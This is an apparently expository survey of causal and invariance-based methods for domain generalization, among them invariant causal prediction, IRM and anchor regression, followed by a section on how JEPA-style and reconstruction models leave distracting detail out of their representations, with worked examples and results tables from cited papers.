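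Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, re-examined three of the tasks where causal inputs did worst. Many inputs outside the causal lists had nearly the same relation to the target in both environments, so they were safe to use. The relation did change for several inputs on the lists, including place of birth and race in the income-prediction task. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that the causal labels were wrong or that unrecorded variables were interfering. But in theory, a stable relation is guaranteed only for all the direct causes taken together. One direct cause's relation to the target can shift just because another has changed, even if every causal label is correct.

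Nastl and Hardt checked whether a single wrong label could explain their result by removing each causal input separately and by adding inputs one at a time to the wider list. Their conclusion held except in the task about students' answers, though several wrong labels at once could still affect it. Yet if careful researchers with access to the medical and social literature cannot identify the causes, the advice to use only causes is hard to follow, whatever its merits in theory.

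Machlanski and colleagues also simulated a target that depended on one causal input and several others, then reversed the sign of the others' contribution in the test data. The model with only the causal input now did better. But their equation adds the other inputs directly into the target, so in a causal graph those inputs would also be parents of the target. The simulation supports preferring stable inputs to unstable ones, which is not quite the same as preferring causes.

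Missing parents may be the most important of these problems, because they can make non-causal inputs valuable after a shift as well as before it. Suppose that

Y = X1 + U + e
V = U + noise

where X1, U and e are independent with variance 1, and the noise in V has variance 0.25. The data include V, which does not affect the target, but not U. Now let the mean of U rise from 0 to 3 in a new environment. The error from X1 alone jumps from 2 to 11. A model with X1 and V goes from 1.2 to 1.56, because V rises with U and corrects most of the difference.

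Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, argue that shifts in such hidden variables explain Nastl and Hardt's results. They study the harder case in which the hidden variable affects both the inputs and the target. In one of their simulations, the target rises with the input in every environment but falls with it in a regression on the combined data. Adding information about the environment, or another variable related to the hidden one, recovers the right direction. Their example of a hidden difference is the rules for food stamp eligibility, which vary between American states.

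Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, in *When Shifts Happen*, a later presentation of this work, repeated the comparison of input lists with five training methods. Accuracy in the new environment, in per cent, was:

| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 69.92 | 76.72 | 77.00 |
| Fully connected network | 69.70 | 73.84 | 73.29 |
| Group DRO | 69.61 | 73.49 | 72.28 |
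| IRM | 61.21 | 62.96 | 64.89 |
| V-REx | 56.62 | 63.53 | 63.06 |

Group DRO trains a model to perform well in the training environment where it does worst, while IRM and V-REx look for relations that hold in all the training environments. The strict list again came last with every method. But the arguably causal list slightly beat the full list with three of the five methods, so these results support using all the plausible causes almost as well as they support using every variable. *Invariant Causal Set Covering Machines* (2023), which used Nastl and Hardt's causal lists on six datasets, also describes a trade-off between understanding a target and predicting it.

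### Do the benchmarks contain the danger?

Models that are more accurate in the training environment are often also more accurate in a new one, a pattern called *accuracy on the line*. Some researchers have taken it as evidence that harmful spurious correlates are rare. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) challenge this inference in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* They derive the conditions under which a shift reveals that a model relies on spurious correlates, and show that the pattern disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading datasets they examined still show the pattern. On their account, these datasets cannot be used to test whether a model ignores spurious correlates, because the correlates still help prediction after the shift.

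Averaging can also conceal failures. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched standard test sets for groups of examples on which the pattern reverses, so that models with higher accuracy in training have lower accuracy after the shift. Such a search will probably find some examples by chance, but the groups they found shared recognisable content and sometimes made up over half of the test set.

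Errors in the training labels can reverse the relationship between networks' accuracy before and after a shift in the data. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) tested networks that classified coloured digits and satellite images. When few labels were wrong, networks that were more accurate before the shift were also more accurate after it, but when many were wrong, they were less accurate after it. On the satellite images, this reversal did not occur if training stopped before the network had fitted all the wrong labels.

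Choosing benchmarks by Salaudeen and colleagues' criterion introduces its own bias, because keeping only the datasets in which spurious correlates fail favors models that drop those correlates. The results can show whether a method can ignore a spurious correlate, but not how often ignoring one is worthwhile. Nastl and Hardt argue that supporters of causal methods should produce real datasets where the methods help, and suggest looking at predictions of hospital deaths across a change in the clinical information system. Salaudeen and colleagues recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic.

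A model's designers can sometimes predict which correlation will not hold when the model is used, even if they don't know the full causal graph. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model trained to detect collapsed lungs in X-ray images. Many of the images of collapsed lungs showed a chest tube, which doctors insert as treatment after diagnosis, and the model came to rely on the tube. The patients who most need such a model have not been diagnosed, so they will not have a tube. The designers could have predicted this failure from the fact that treatment follows diagnosis.

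## Can data from several environments show which variables to drop?

In the running example, an analyst can use data from a second environment to learn that X2 should be dropped. More data from the first environment would not show this, because X2 improves predictions there. Suppose that in the second environment the variance of X1 is 4 instead of 1 and the variance of h is 10 instead of 1, while the equations Y = X1 + e and X2 = Y + h stay the same.

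Between the first environment and the second, the target's correlation with X1 rises from 0.71 to 0.89, and its correlation with X2 falls from 0.82 to 0.58. An analyst who knows which environment each record came from can separate the cause from the effect by comparing fitted models, but not by comparing correlations, since both correlations change. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, point out that machine learning researchers usually lose track of which environment each example came from, because they shuffle all their examples together before training.

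### Testing every set of inputs

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned the comparison into a procedure called *invariant causal prediction*. The analyst takes every subset of the inputs, including the empty one, and tests whether its relation to the target is the same in all environments. The method then returns the inputs that appear in every subset that passed. For the two environments above, with unlimited data, the fitted models are:

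| Inputs | Weights in environment 1 | Weights in environment 2 | Errors | Unchanged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | – | 2 and 5 | no |
| X1 | 1 | 1 | 1 and 1 | yes |
| X2 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.667 and 3.333 | no |
| X1 and X2 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.909 and 0.091 | 0.5 and 0.909 | no |

With no inputs, the best prediction is the average of Y, so the error is the variance of Y. Only the set {X1} passes, so the method returns X1.

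The last step protects against false claims by keeping only the inputs that all passing sets share. If nobody has intervened on the target, its relation to its causal parents is the same in every environment, so the set of parents should pass. Any input found in every passing set must then be a parent. If the test wrongly rejects the set of parents at most 5% of the time, the final list includes a non-parent at most 5% of the time.

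The analyst doesn't need to know which variables differ between the environments, or why. But the main version of the method assumes that no hidden variable affects both the target and its causes. The analyst also needs a suitable source of environments. Splitting one dataset at random produces environments that don't differ, and splitting it by the value of X2 would disturb the relation between X1 and the target.

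Peters and colleagues illustrate the test with measurements of gene activity in yeast, some from ordinary cells and some from cells in which experimenters had disabled a gene. The activity of one gene, YMR321C, varied much more in the second group, so the empty set of predictors failed. Given the activity of another gene, YPL273W, the groups no longer differed significantly, so the set containing only YPL273W passed, although the experimenters had disabled neither gene.

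### Why the list is often empty

Suppose only the variance of h changes between the two environments. X1 still passes, but the target now has a variance of 2 in both, so the empty set passes too. No input belongs to both sets, so the method returns nothing. This is a reasonable answer, because X1 and Y have the same joint distribution in both environments. If all the variables are normally distributed, these data cannot show whether X1 affects Y or Y affects X1.

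The method can also miss a cause because another variable can replace it. *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-Environment Data* (Zhang, Mazumder and Taeb, 2026) gives an example with four inputs. X1 and X3 affect the target, X2 affects X3, and the target affects X4. The environments differ only through changes to X1 and X2. Since X3 depends on X2 in the same way in every environment, X2 can replace X3 in a model without making the relation unstable. Six sets of inputs pass, and only X1 is in all of them, so the method misses X3.

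The usual test can also accept sets of variables that it should reject. For each set, it fits one regression to the combined data and checks whether the errors have the same mean and variance in every environment. Zhang and colleagues describe a case where Y = X1 + e and X2 is a noisy copy of X1. X1 has a variance of 1 in one environment and 4 in the other, while the noise in X2 has a variance of 4 and then 1. The best weight on X2 alone is 0.2 in the first environment and 0.8 in the second. The combined regression gives it a weight of 0.5, which leaves an error variance of 2.25 in both environments, so X2 passes. X1 also passes on its own, and because no variable is in both sets, the final list is empty. Comparing the weights between environments would have shown that X2 should be rejected.

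Many targets are yes-or-no outcomes, counts or survival times, which need different tests. A set of inputs passes if the environment adds no information about the target once those inputs are known. This property is called conditional independence, and Shah and Peters proved that no general test of it exists when the inputs are continuous. In *Model-based causal feature selection for general response types*, Kook, Saengkyongam and colleagues (2023) therefore assume that the target depends on its causes through a particular family of regression models.

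For a yes-or-no target, they adapt Shah and Peters' test. They use a set of inputs to predict both the target and the environment each record came from, and the set fails if the errors in the two predictions are correlated. In a simulation where the target had one cause and one effect, the model that used both as inputs was the most accurate, but the cause alone was the only non-empty set that passed.

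### Training for invariance

With 20 inputs there are about a million subsets to test. Images raise a further problem, because a single pixel has no stable meaning, so no subset of pixels corresponds to the shape of a cow. Arjovsky and colleagues proposed *invariant risk minimisation* (IRM), which trains a model to build a suitable representation instead of choosing among the given inputs. Write Φ for the representation, w for the final step that turns it into a prediction, and R_e for the error in environment e. IRM looks for the Φ and w that

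minimise the sum of R_e(w, Φ) over the training environments,
where w is also the best final step for Φ in each environment separately.

Checking this condition exactly would require solving a separate optimisation problem for every environment at each step of training. The practical version multiplies the model's predictions by a number w, fixed at 1, and asks whether changing that number would help. It minimises

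sum over environments of [ R_e + λ · (slope of R_e with respect to w, at w = 1)² ]

If rescaling the predictions cannot reduce the error in an environment, the slope there is zero. In the running example, the model with weights of 0.5 on both inputs has a slope of 0 in the first environment. In the second its slope is 4.5, because smaller predictions would be more accurate there, and the penalty is λ times 20.25. Only two linear rules have no penalty in either environment. One always predicts zero, and the other gives X1 a weight of 1 and X2 a weight of 0. The X1 rule has the smaller error, so a large λ favours it.

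IRM and invariant causal prediction can give different answers, depending on which variances change:

| Variances that change | Invariant causal prediction returns | IRM uses |
|---|---|---|
| X1 and h | X1 | X1 |
| h only | nothing | X1 |
| X1 only | X1 | X1 and X2 |
| X1 and e | nothing | X1 |

When only X1 changes, the model with both inputs has the same weights and the same error in each environment. IRM selects this model because it has the lowest error of all the invariant models, but the model will fail if h changes later. Invariant causal prediction drops X2 because X1 alone passes the test. The last row shows Arjovsky and colleagues' own example, in which the target is noisier in one environment than in the other. X1 keeps a weight of 1, but its error changes, so every set of inputs fails the stricter test.

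A simpler idea is to minimise the largest error in any training environment, as group DRO does. In the first row of the table, this gives weights of 0.909 and 0.091, the best weights for the harder environment, so the model still uses X2. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that under mild conditions this approach amounts to minimising a weighted average of the training errors. It can prepare a model for mixtures of its training environments, but it does not favour dropping a correlate that improves predictions in all of them.

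### Coloured digits

To test IRM on images, Arjovsky and colleagues trained networks to classify handwritten digits as below 5 or not. They gave a quarter of the images the wrong label, so a model using only shape could be right at most 75% of the time. They also coloured each digit red or green. The colour matched the label in 80% of the images in one training environment and 90% in the other, but in only 10% of the test images.

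| Method | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

IRM removed most of the reliance on colour, although colour had not been specified as the problem. The test suited the method, because colour was the only unstable feature and its link to the label differed between the training environments. If colour had matched the label 85% of the time in both environments, the only difference between colour and shape in the training data would have been that colour predicted the label better.

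### How many environments?

Arjovsky and colleagues proved that linear IRM finds a relation that holds in every environment if the training environments are varied enough and number at least about

d − r + d/r

Here d is the number of inputs and r is the number of independent quantities that the representation keeps. In one of their simulations, the data had ten causes of the target and ten effects, so the formula gives 12 environments. With only three, IRM estimated the weights more accurately than ordinary training or invariant causal prediction. But they could not prove a similar result for non-linear models, which include the networks that classified the digits.

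A pair of effects shows how too few environments can mislead IRM. Suppose that the target has two effects, X2 and X3, each with independent noise of variance 1:

Environment 1: X2 = Y + noise, X3 = 2Y + noise
Environment 2: X2 = 2Y + noise, X3 = Y + noise

Each link changes, but in both environments X2 + X3 equals 3Y plus noise of variance 2. A representation that keeps X1 and this sum therefore satisfies IRM's condition. Its error is 0.18, compared with 1 for X1 alone, so IRM selects it. In a third environment where the links are 1 and −1, the sum contains no information about the target, and the error rises to 1.82. Invariant causal prediction would avoid this problem here, because it fits X2 and X3 separately and their weights change between environments.

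Elan Rosenfeld and others proved in 2020 that this problem is general. In their linear model, IRM can fail whenever there are at least as many spurious features as environments. They also showed that a non-linear model can satisfy IRM's condition almost perfectly on the training environments and still behave like an ordinarily trained model on sufficiently different data. According to Zhang and colleagues, the result of training with the practical penalty can also depend on the starting weights and on settings such as λ.

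IRM can discard a relevant variable if the model is too simple. For example, if Y = X² and the variance of X differs between environments, the best straight line has a slope of zero in each environment. A linear version of IRM would then give X no weight, even though X alone determines Y.

### DomainBed

Also in 2020, Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz, who had both helped to develop IRM, compared it with similar methods on a shared set of tests called DomainBed. They used seven collections of images, each with several environments, and gave every method comparable networks and tuning. Ordinary training on the combined data did about as well as IRM and the similar methods.

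One reason is that in practice the analyst has to choose λ without seeing the test environment. On the coloured digits, ordinary training is more accurate than IRM in the training environments, so an analyst who chose λ by accuracy on held-out training examples would set it to zero. Holding out a whole training environment would not help, because colour predicts the label well in both training environments.

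The DomainBed comparison showed that earlier reports of progress had depended partly on how carefully researchers tuned the methods they compared. It did not show that invariance is useless, because DomainBed may be one of the benchmarks Salaudeen and colleagues object to, in which spurious correlates still help.

### A compromise

*Anchor regression*, which Dominik Rothenhäusler and others developed, reduces the weight on unstable inputs without necessarily removing them. It minimises

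(error within environments) + γ · (average squared mean error of the environments)

An environment's mean error is how far the predictions there are too high or too low on average. With γ = 1, the method is ordinary least squares on the combined data, and a larger γ penalises predictions that are systematically wrong in some environment.

Suppose that the variances of X1, e and h are all 1, and that the mean of h is −1 in one training environment and +1 in the other. Anchor regression then gives X2 a weight of 1/(2 + γ) and X1 the rest. This rule has the smallest possible worst-case error over all environments in which the mean of h is at most sqrt(γ) from zero. With γ = 9, it covers shifts of up to 3. The errors in new environments are:

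| Mean of h | Least squares | Anchor regression, γ = 9 | X1 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.56 | 0.91 | 1 |
| 10 | 11.67 | 1.66 | 1 |

Anchor regression predicts better than X1 alone until the shift reaches about 4.5, so an analyst who can put a limit on future shifts need not drop X2 completely. Without such a limit, the analyst would have to guess γ. This form of the method also responds only to changes in averages. In the first table of this section, every variable has a mean of zero in both environments, so anchor regression would give the same weights as least squares on the combined data.

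### The cost of the search

Checking every subset of variables is slow, and there may be no fast method that always works. Yihong Gu and colleagues proved in 2025 that deciding whether any useful invariant linear model exists is NP-hard, even with only two environments. A fast method that always gave the right answer would also solve a large class of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. The result concerns the worst case, so typical datasets may be easier.

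Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, describe a different obstacle. They construct data in which an exhaustive search finds the invariant relation from a moderate number of examples, but any fast method that found it would also solve a problem that is assumed, though not proved, to be hard. Two environments are enough for the construction. The data include a spurious feature, an effect of the target whose strength differs between environments, but this feature is easy to detect by comparing the environments. The difficulty is in finding the few relevant inputs among the rest, as in the sparse parity problem. The theorem is therefore more about finding relevant inputs than about removing spurious ones.

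The same work measures how diverse the environments are. Roughly, its measure γ (unrelated to the γ in anchor regression) is how much the average of a spurious feature differs between environments for the same values of the relevant features. If γ is zero, even unlimited data may not reveal which features are spurious. In the main case that Zhou and colleagues analyse, the number of examples needed from each environment is proportional to

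k(d − k) / (E · γ²)

where d is the number of dimensions in the data, k is the number that carry the invariant relation, and E is the number of environments. Doubling the number of environments halves the examples needed from each, while doubling their diversity cuts them to a quarter. This assumes that the environments disturb every spurious direction, which the pair of effects above did not satisfy. Zhou and colleagues suggest estimating diversity before blaming an algorithm for a failure.

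Zhang and colleagues reduce the cost of the search in practice. For each set of inputs, they fit a separate regression in every environment and compute a score that is zero only if the weights and the errors all match. With two environments, and equal importance given to both parts, the score is

(sum of squared differences in weights) + (difference in errors)²

In the first table of this section, X1 alone scores 0, both inputs score 0.50, X2 alone scores 7.2 and the empty set scores 9. To test whether an input is a cause, the method finds the lowest score among the sets that leave it out. For X1 that score is 7.2, so every invariant set must include X1. For X2 it is 0, so there is no evidence that X2 is needed. With real data, the analyst also has to judge whether a score is larger than chance would produce, and the researchers do this by simulation.

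To avoid scoring every set of inputs, a computer program first solves an easier version of the problem in which an input can be partly included. The solution gives a lower limit on the scores of a group of sets. If that limit is worse than the best score found so far, the program discards the group. An analyst who stops the program early still learns how far the best set found could be from the optimum. The search remains slow in the worst case. Zhang and colleagues report that in simulations and on data from a controlled physical system, their test found more of the true causes than invariant causal prediction did, while keeping false discoveries under control.

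They also propose an estimator that searches for all the causes at once by combining the score with prediction error and a penalty on the number of inputs. In their example with four inputs, the estimator ranks X1 and X3 above X1 and X2, because X3 predicts the target better than its stand-in, X2. But the set that adds X4, an effect of the target, is also invariant and predicts better still. As with IRM, the estimator can reliably drop an effect like X4 only if an environment disturbs it.

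### Making each input choose a role

*Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (Zhang, Shen and Zhang, 2026) models the spurious inputs as well as the target. In its model, each input either helps determine the target, with one weight shared by all environments, or depends on the target, with a separate weight in each environment. The method computes the probability of each assignment of inputs to these two roles, given the data.

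The researchers give conditions under which the data identify the right assignment. Apart from a condition that rules out exact compensation between inputs, the two main requirements are:

- Leaving out a cause must change the mean or variance of what remains unexplained from one environment to another.
- The strength of the spurious inputs' links to the target, relative to their noise, must also change.

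In the running example, the first condition fails when only h changes, and the second fails when only X1 changes. These are the two cases in which invariant causal prediction returned nothing and IRM kept X2. The conditions are sufficient but may not be necessary, so the method could still succeed in some cases where they fail.

An invariance test alone does not exclude noise inputs, because adding one to an invariant set leaves the set invariant. Intersecting the sets that pass the test removes noise inputs, since a set that passes with one also passes without it. The Bayesian method instead finds a group of equivalent sets, each containing the true causes and possibly some noise inputs, and then removes the noise inputs by ordinary variable selection. This selection is safer than usual because the first step has already excluded variables that the target affects.

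### Limits for an environment nobody has seen

A predictor that passes a test in the known environments can still make large errors in a new one. In *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025) calculate an upper limit on this error from a causal graph on which the analyst has marked the mechanisms that may differ in the new environment. Their method searches among the models that fit the known data and agree with the graph for the one that gives the predictor its largest error. It can then retrain the predictor against that worst case and repeat the search.

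Low error in the known environments does not guarantee low error in a new one. In a simulation, a predictor that used the target's causes and an unstable variable had errors of 1% and 4% in two known environments but 49% in a third. Another predictor, which used only an effect of the target, had errors between 3% and 5% in all three, because the mechanism behind that effect did not change. A predictor that used only the causes was also stable, but its error was 20%. An analyst would need a graph that correctly marked the effect's mechanism as unchanging to know in advance that the second predictor was safe, and data from the first two environments alone could not guarantee such a graph.

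### Environments written into a prompt

Hospitals often cannot share the patient records that invariant causal prediction requires. In *Eliciting associations between clinical variables from LLMs via comparison questions across populations*, Kabus, Kordtomeikel and colleagues (2026) tried to obtain the necessary correlations from a language model, gpt-oss-120b. They described three imaginary patients, giving a first measurement for all three and a second measurement only for the third, and asked whether the third patient was more like the first or the second. By varying the numbers, they estimated how strongly the second measurement affected the model's answers, and from this the correlation those answers implied. Asking the model for the correlation directly gave much more scattered answers. For fine-particle pollution and total lung capacity, those answers clustered around one positive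 and one negative value.

The environments were short descriptions of patient groups, such as long-term smokers at a clinic or city residents exposed to polluted air. There were three for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) and three for multiple sclerosis. The researchers applied invariant causal prediction to the resulting correlations, and five links survived:

| Disease | Possible cause | Target |
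|---|---|---|
| COPD | amount smoked | how well gas passes from the lungs to the blood |
| COPD | fine-particle pollution | total lung capacity |
| COPD | body mass index | resistance in the small airways |
| Multiple sclerosis | volume of severe brain lesions | disability score |
| Multiple sclerosis | GFAP, a protein in the blood | speed in a test of hand function |

The method did not retain smoking as a cause of the standard measure of airflow obstruction, although the clinical relation is clear. Kabus and colleagues attribute this to the method being conservative.

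The surviving links depend heavily on the threshold for rejecting a set. At the 5% level the researchers used, several sets passed or failed narrowly, with p-values between 0.048 and 0.061. At the 1% level, fewer sets would fail, so the passing sets would have less in common, and only the links from smoking to gas transfer and from GFAP to hand function would remain.

The researchers also tested only sets with at least one input. Their test compares weights between environments, so the empty set, which has no weights, would always pass. Including it would have emptied every list, as in the example where only h changed. Even a robust result would describe the relations implied by the language model's answers, which Kabus and colleagues say may differ from those in real patients.

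## How can a model of images or surroundings leave out detail?

An analyst can drop a variable from a table of patient records by deleting its column. In a video of a street, no fixed set of pixels corresponds to the moving leaves, so a model can ignore them only by leaving them out of its *representation*, the internal summary of its input from which it computes a prediction. The *encoder* is the part of the model that turns an image into a representation. A *distractor* is material, such as the leaves, that has no bearing on the right answer.

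### The information bottleneck

In 1999 Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek proposed a general rule for what a summary should keep, the *information bottleneck*. If X is the input, Z the representation and Y the target, the encoder should minimise

I(X; Z) − β · I(Z; Y)

The first term penalizes information that the representation carries about the input, and the second rewards information that it carries about the target. The designer chooses β, which sets how many extra bits about the input the representation can carry in exchange for one more bit about the target.

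Suppose an image consists of 11 pixels, each black or white at random, the target is the colour of the first pixel, and β is 2. A copy of the whole image carries 11 bits about the image and one about the target, so it scores 11 − 2 = 9. A representation that never changes scores 0. Keeping only the first pixel scores 1 − 2 = −1, the lowest possible score. If β were below 1, keeping only the first pixel would score above 0, so the constant representation would score lowest.

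The rule removes noise inputs but not spurious correlates. In the running example, X2 carries information about the target that X1 lacks, so an encoder with a large enough β keeps that information. The rule also needs a target, and a model that learns from unlabelled video has none. Its designers have to choose what it predicts, and their choice determines what the representation keeps.

### Rebuilding the image or predicting a summary

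Designers can choose the image itself. In *reconstruction*, the encoder E receives a damaged copy of an image x, for example with some patches hidden, and a second network, the decoder D, tries to restore the original. Training minimises the average of

‖x − D(E(damaged x))‖²

which is the squared error added up over all the pixels. The leaves count in this sum as much as anything else of the same size and contrast.

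*Joint-embedding* methods compare representations instead of pixels. They take two altered versions of one image, called views, and train the encoder to give both nearly the same representation. A *joint-embedding predictive architecture*, or JEPA, adds a predictor g, which estimates the representation of a hidden patch or a later frame from the representation of what is visible. Training minimises the average of

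‖g(f(visible part)) − f(hidden part)‖²

where f is the encoder. If f leaves out the leaves, the predictor never has to predict them.

In the simplest example, each image consists of two independent numbers, a signal with variance 1 and noise with variance 4, and the representation can hold only one number. A reconstruction model keeps the noise, because losing the signal gives an error of 1, while losing the noise would give an error of 4.

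The joint-embedding model receives two views with the same signal and freshly drawn noise, and its representation must have a variance of 1 so that it cannot be constant. The two representations are identical if the model stores the signal, but if it stores the noise, halved to give it a variance of 1, they are unrelated numbers whose average squared difference is 2. The model therefore keeps the signal. This result is largely due to the views. A model that had to reconstruct the second view from the first would also store the signal, since the noise in one view doesn't help predict the noise in the other.

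Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) proved a theorem about this comparison for linear models in *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction*. In their setting, each image already contains noise, and the training program adds more noise of the same kind, with α² times the variance, before the encoder processes the image. The reconstruction model must reconstruct the image with its original noise. In the example, storing the noise reduces the reconstruction error by 4/(1 + α²) and storing the signal reduces it by 1. Reconstruction therefore drops the noise only if α² is above 3, whereas joint embedding drops it for any α² above 0.

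Reconstruction is the better choice when the noise is weak and the views are badly chosen. For example, if the noise has a variance of 0.25 and the training program adds a variation of 0.5 to the signal instead of the noise, reconstruction still keeps the signal, which is larger than the noise. The joint-embedding model keeps the noise, because both views now share it, and switches to the signal only once α² exceeds 0.5. With one signal component, joint embedding needs less well-matched distortions than reconstruction when the noise has a higher variance than the signal, and better-matched ones when it has a lower variance.

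Without labels, more training images do not remove this requirement, and both methods can still keep the noise. By contrast, Van Assel and colleagues prove that a linear model trained on enough labelled examples learns to ignore the noise whatever the distortions, because the same label appears with many different kinds of noise. The theorem also assumes that the representation has exactly as many dimensions as there are signal components. If it had a spare dimension in the example, the joint-embedding model would have to store the noise as well, because its representation must vary in every dimension.

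The researchers then tested deep networks on photographs with increasing levels of corruption. They trained a linear classifier on each network's representations and measured its percentage accuracy at the mildest and most severe levels.

| Method | Pixelation | Random noise | Zoom blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE (reconstruction) | 64.9 → 46.8 | 61.6 → 44.8 | 64.1 → 51.3 |
| DINO (joint embedding) | 68.7 → 60.2 | 67.6 → 59.0 | 69.4 → 64.9 |
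| BYOL (joint embedding) | 66.7 → 58.7 | 67.2 → 56.4 | 70.1 → 63.8 |

On average, MAE lost about a quarter of its accuracy, DINO 10.5% and BYOL 12.4%. A linear classifier measures what is easy to read off a representation, which puts reconstruction models such as MAE at a disadvantage. Van Assel and colleagues note that these models usually need further training on a task before they do well at it.

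### LeCun's case for prediction in representation space

Yann LeCun, who proposed JEPA in 2022, explains his reasons for it in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation. A language model can assign a probability to every possible next word because the number of words is finite. Nobody knows how to do the same for every possible next frame of a video, and most of the detail in that frame cannot be predicted from the earlier ones. LeCun argues that scientists deal with unpredictable detail by choosing a representation that leaves it out. For example, the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, gives the pressure of a gas without using the position or velocity of any molecule. A JEPA is meant to learn such representations, keeping as much information about the input as it can still predict.

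The gas law supports only part of this argument. Physicists can leave out the molecules because these are, in Woodward's term, conditionally irrelevant given the temperature and the other large-scale variables, whether or not anyone can predict them. A model that keeps only what it can predict may discard an important detail that is hard to predict, such as a child about to run into the road, and keep an irrelevant one that is easy to predict, such as the wall behind the child.

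*A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and Stathaki, 2026) addresses details that can't be predicted. If the visible part of a photograph shows a pavement, a parked car and open sky, the hidden patch might contain a hydrant, a pedestrian or a traffic signal. An ordinary JEPA makes a single prediction, and the one that minimises squared error is the average of the possible representations, which may not match any of them. The new version gives the predictor a random variable, whose distribution it learns from the visible part, so that different draws produce different completions. It also indicates where its predictions are likely to be wrong. The researchers report that these additions did not make the representations less useful for classifying images, though their main results come from single training runs.

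### Backgrounds that are too easy to predict

If the encoder outputs the same numbers for every image, the JEPA's prediction error is zero, but the model has learned nothing. This failure is called *collapse*, and LeCun describes preventing it as the main difficulty of the approach. To avoid collapse, some methods penalise representations that vary too little from one image to the next. Others push the representations towards a bell-shaped distribution, or compute the hidden part's representation with a slowly updated copy of the encoder.

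These measures do not prevent a partial collapse that Sobal, LeCun and colleagues (2022) described in *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features*. They made 17-frame videos of a dot moving over a noisy background, and gave the model the distance the dot moved at each step. After training, they tested whether a linear readout could find the dot's position from the representation. When the noise changed in every frame, the JEPA models ignored it. When each video had its own fixed background, the readout could not find the dot from their representations. With models trained by reconstruction, the readout found the dot in both cases as long as the noise was not too bright.

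An encoder can meet the training objective by copying the background and ignoring the dot. The background stays the same from frame to frame, so predicting no change gives zero error. It also differs between videos, so the representations vary as much as the anti-collapse penalty requires. Sobal and colleagues suggest that a JEPA trained on dashboard videos might likewise represent the clouds, which are easy to predict, and ignore the other drivers.

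Gulati and Nemenman (2026), in *Contrast encodes inductive bias*, found the same failure in videos of a real pendulum with added noise, and traced it to the *contrastive* training that some of these models use. In this training, the model has to pick the correct future frame from a set of candidates by comparing representations. The other candidates usually come from different videos at the same moment. If each video has its own fixed background, the background alone identifies the correct candidate, so the encoder can succeed without representing the pendulum.

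Their remedy is to take all the candidates from the same video. The candidates then share a background, so an encoder that represents only the background can do no better than chance. With 17 candidates, its loss is ln 17, or 2.83, which it can reduce only by representing something that changes during the video. The remedy rewards predictive information within a given video, whereas the usual training rewards predictive information across videos at a given moment. Treating each video as an environment, as the methods in the previous section do, gives the same comparison.

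The effect on the pendulum was visible when the model represented each frame with two numbers. Without noise, the plotted frames formed a ring, and a frame's position on the ring followed the pendulum's angle. Fixed backgrounds broke the ring into separate clusters for each video. Choosing candidates from the same video restored the ring.

Gulati and Nemenman state limits to this remedy. A background that changes over about the length of a video is harder to remove, although longer videos reduce the error. Each video also has to show enough of the system's possible states, but if a pendulum swings through more than one full period, the training pushes apart frames that show it in the same position. They tested only contrastive methods and leave open whether the remedy works with other methods.

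### Robot videos and the inverse-dynamics term

*H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026), a study from LeCun's group, reports the background problem on DROID, a collection of robot videos in which the scene, lighting and objects change from one recording to the next. The paper proves that a penalty based only on the overall distribution of the representations cannot rule the problem out. Given enough different scenes, an encoder can assign each scene a fixed representation so that the whole collection has exactly the required distribution. Each representation then stays constant within its video, so the prediction error is also zero.

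They therefore added an *inverse-dynamics* term, which trains the model to infer the robot's action from the representations immediately before and after it. If the encoder records only the scene, these two representations are the same, so the model cannot infer the action from them. If the actions also have a variance of 1 and cannot be predicted from the scene, the model's error on this term is at least 1. The researchers gave the term a weight of 50, so ignoring the robot would add at least 50 to the training loss.

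They scored the model's plans without running them on a robot, by comparing the planned path of the robot's hand with the path a human operator had chosen. A score of 0% means leaving the arm still, and 100% means matching the operator. Without the inverse-dynamics term, the plans scored worse than leaving the arm still. With it, a model with a single level of representation scored about 31%.

The models did not need the extra term in the same group's simulated tasks, where the camera and background never changed. An encoder that recorded only an unchanging background would give every video the same representation, which the ordinary anti-collapse penalty already prevents. A method can therefore pass every test in a single laboratory scene but fail when the scenes vary.

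### Leaving out more at each level

LeCun expects models to use a hierarchy, in which higher levels discard more detail and predict further ahead. Zhang and colleagues built such a hierarchy by stacking JEPAs, so that each level takes its input from the one below and predicts over steps twice as long.

In one test, the model represented a simulated four-legged robot walking through a maze at several levels. A small network trained on these representations could recover the robot's position at every level, but the robot's posture became harder to recover at each higher level. The legs swing back and forth many times while the robot crosses the maze, so their position far ahead is hard to predict. In another test, the higher levels kept the agent's position but lost that of a distractor that occasionally jumped to a random place.

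This did not happen in tasks where a robot pushed a block or lifted a cube. In those tasks, the fastest-changing part of the scene changed less than twice as fast as the slowest, and the second level kept nearly everything. The hierarchy separates details by how fast they change, so it helps only when the irrelevant details change faster than the relevant ones. A fixed background changes the least, and the DROID models needed the inverse-dynamics term at both levels.

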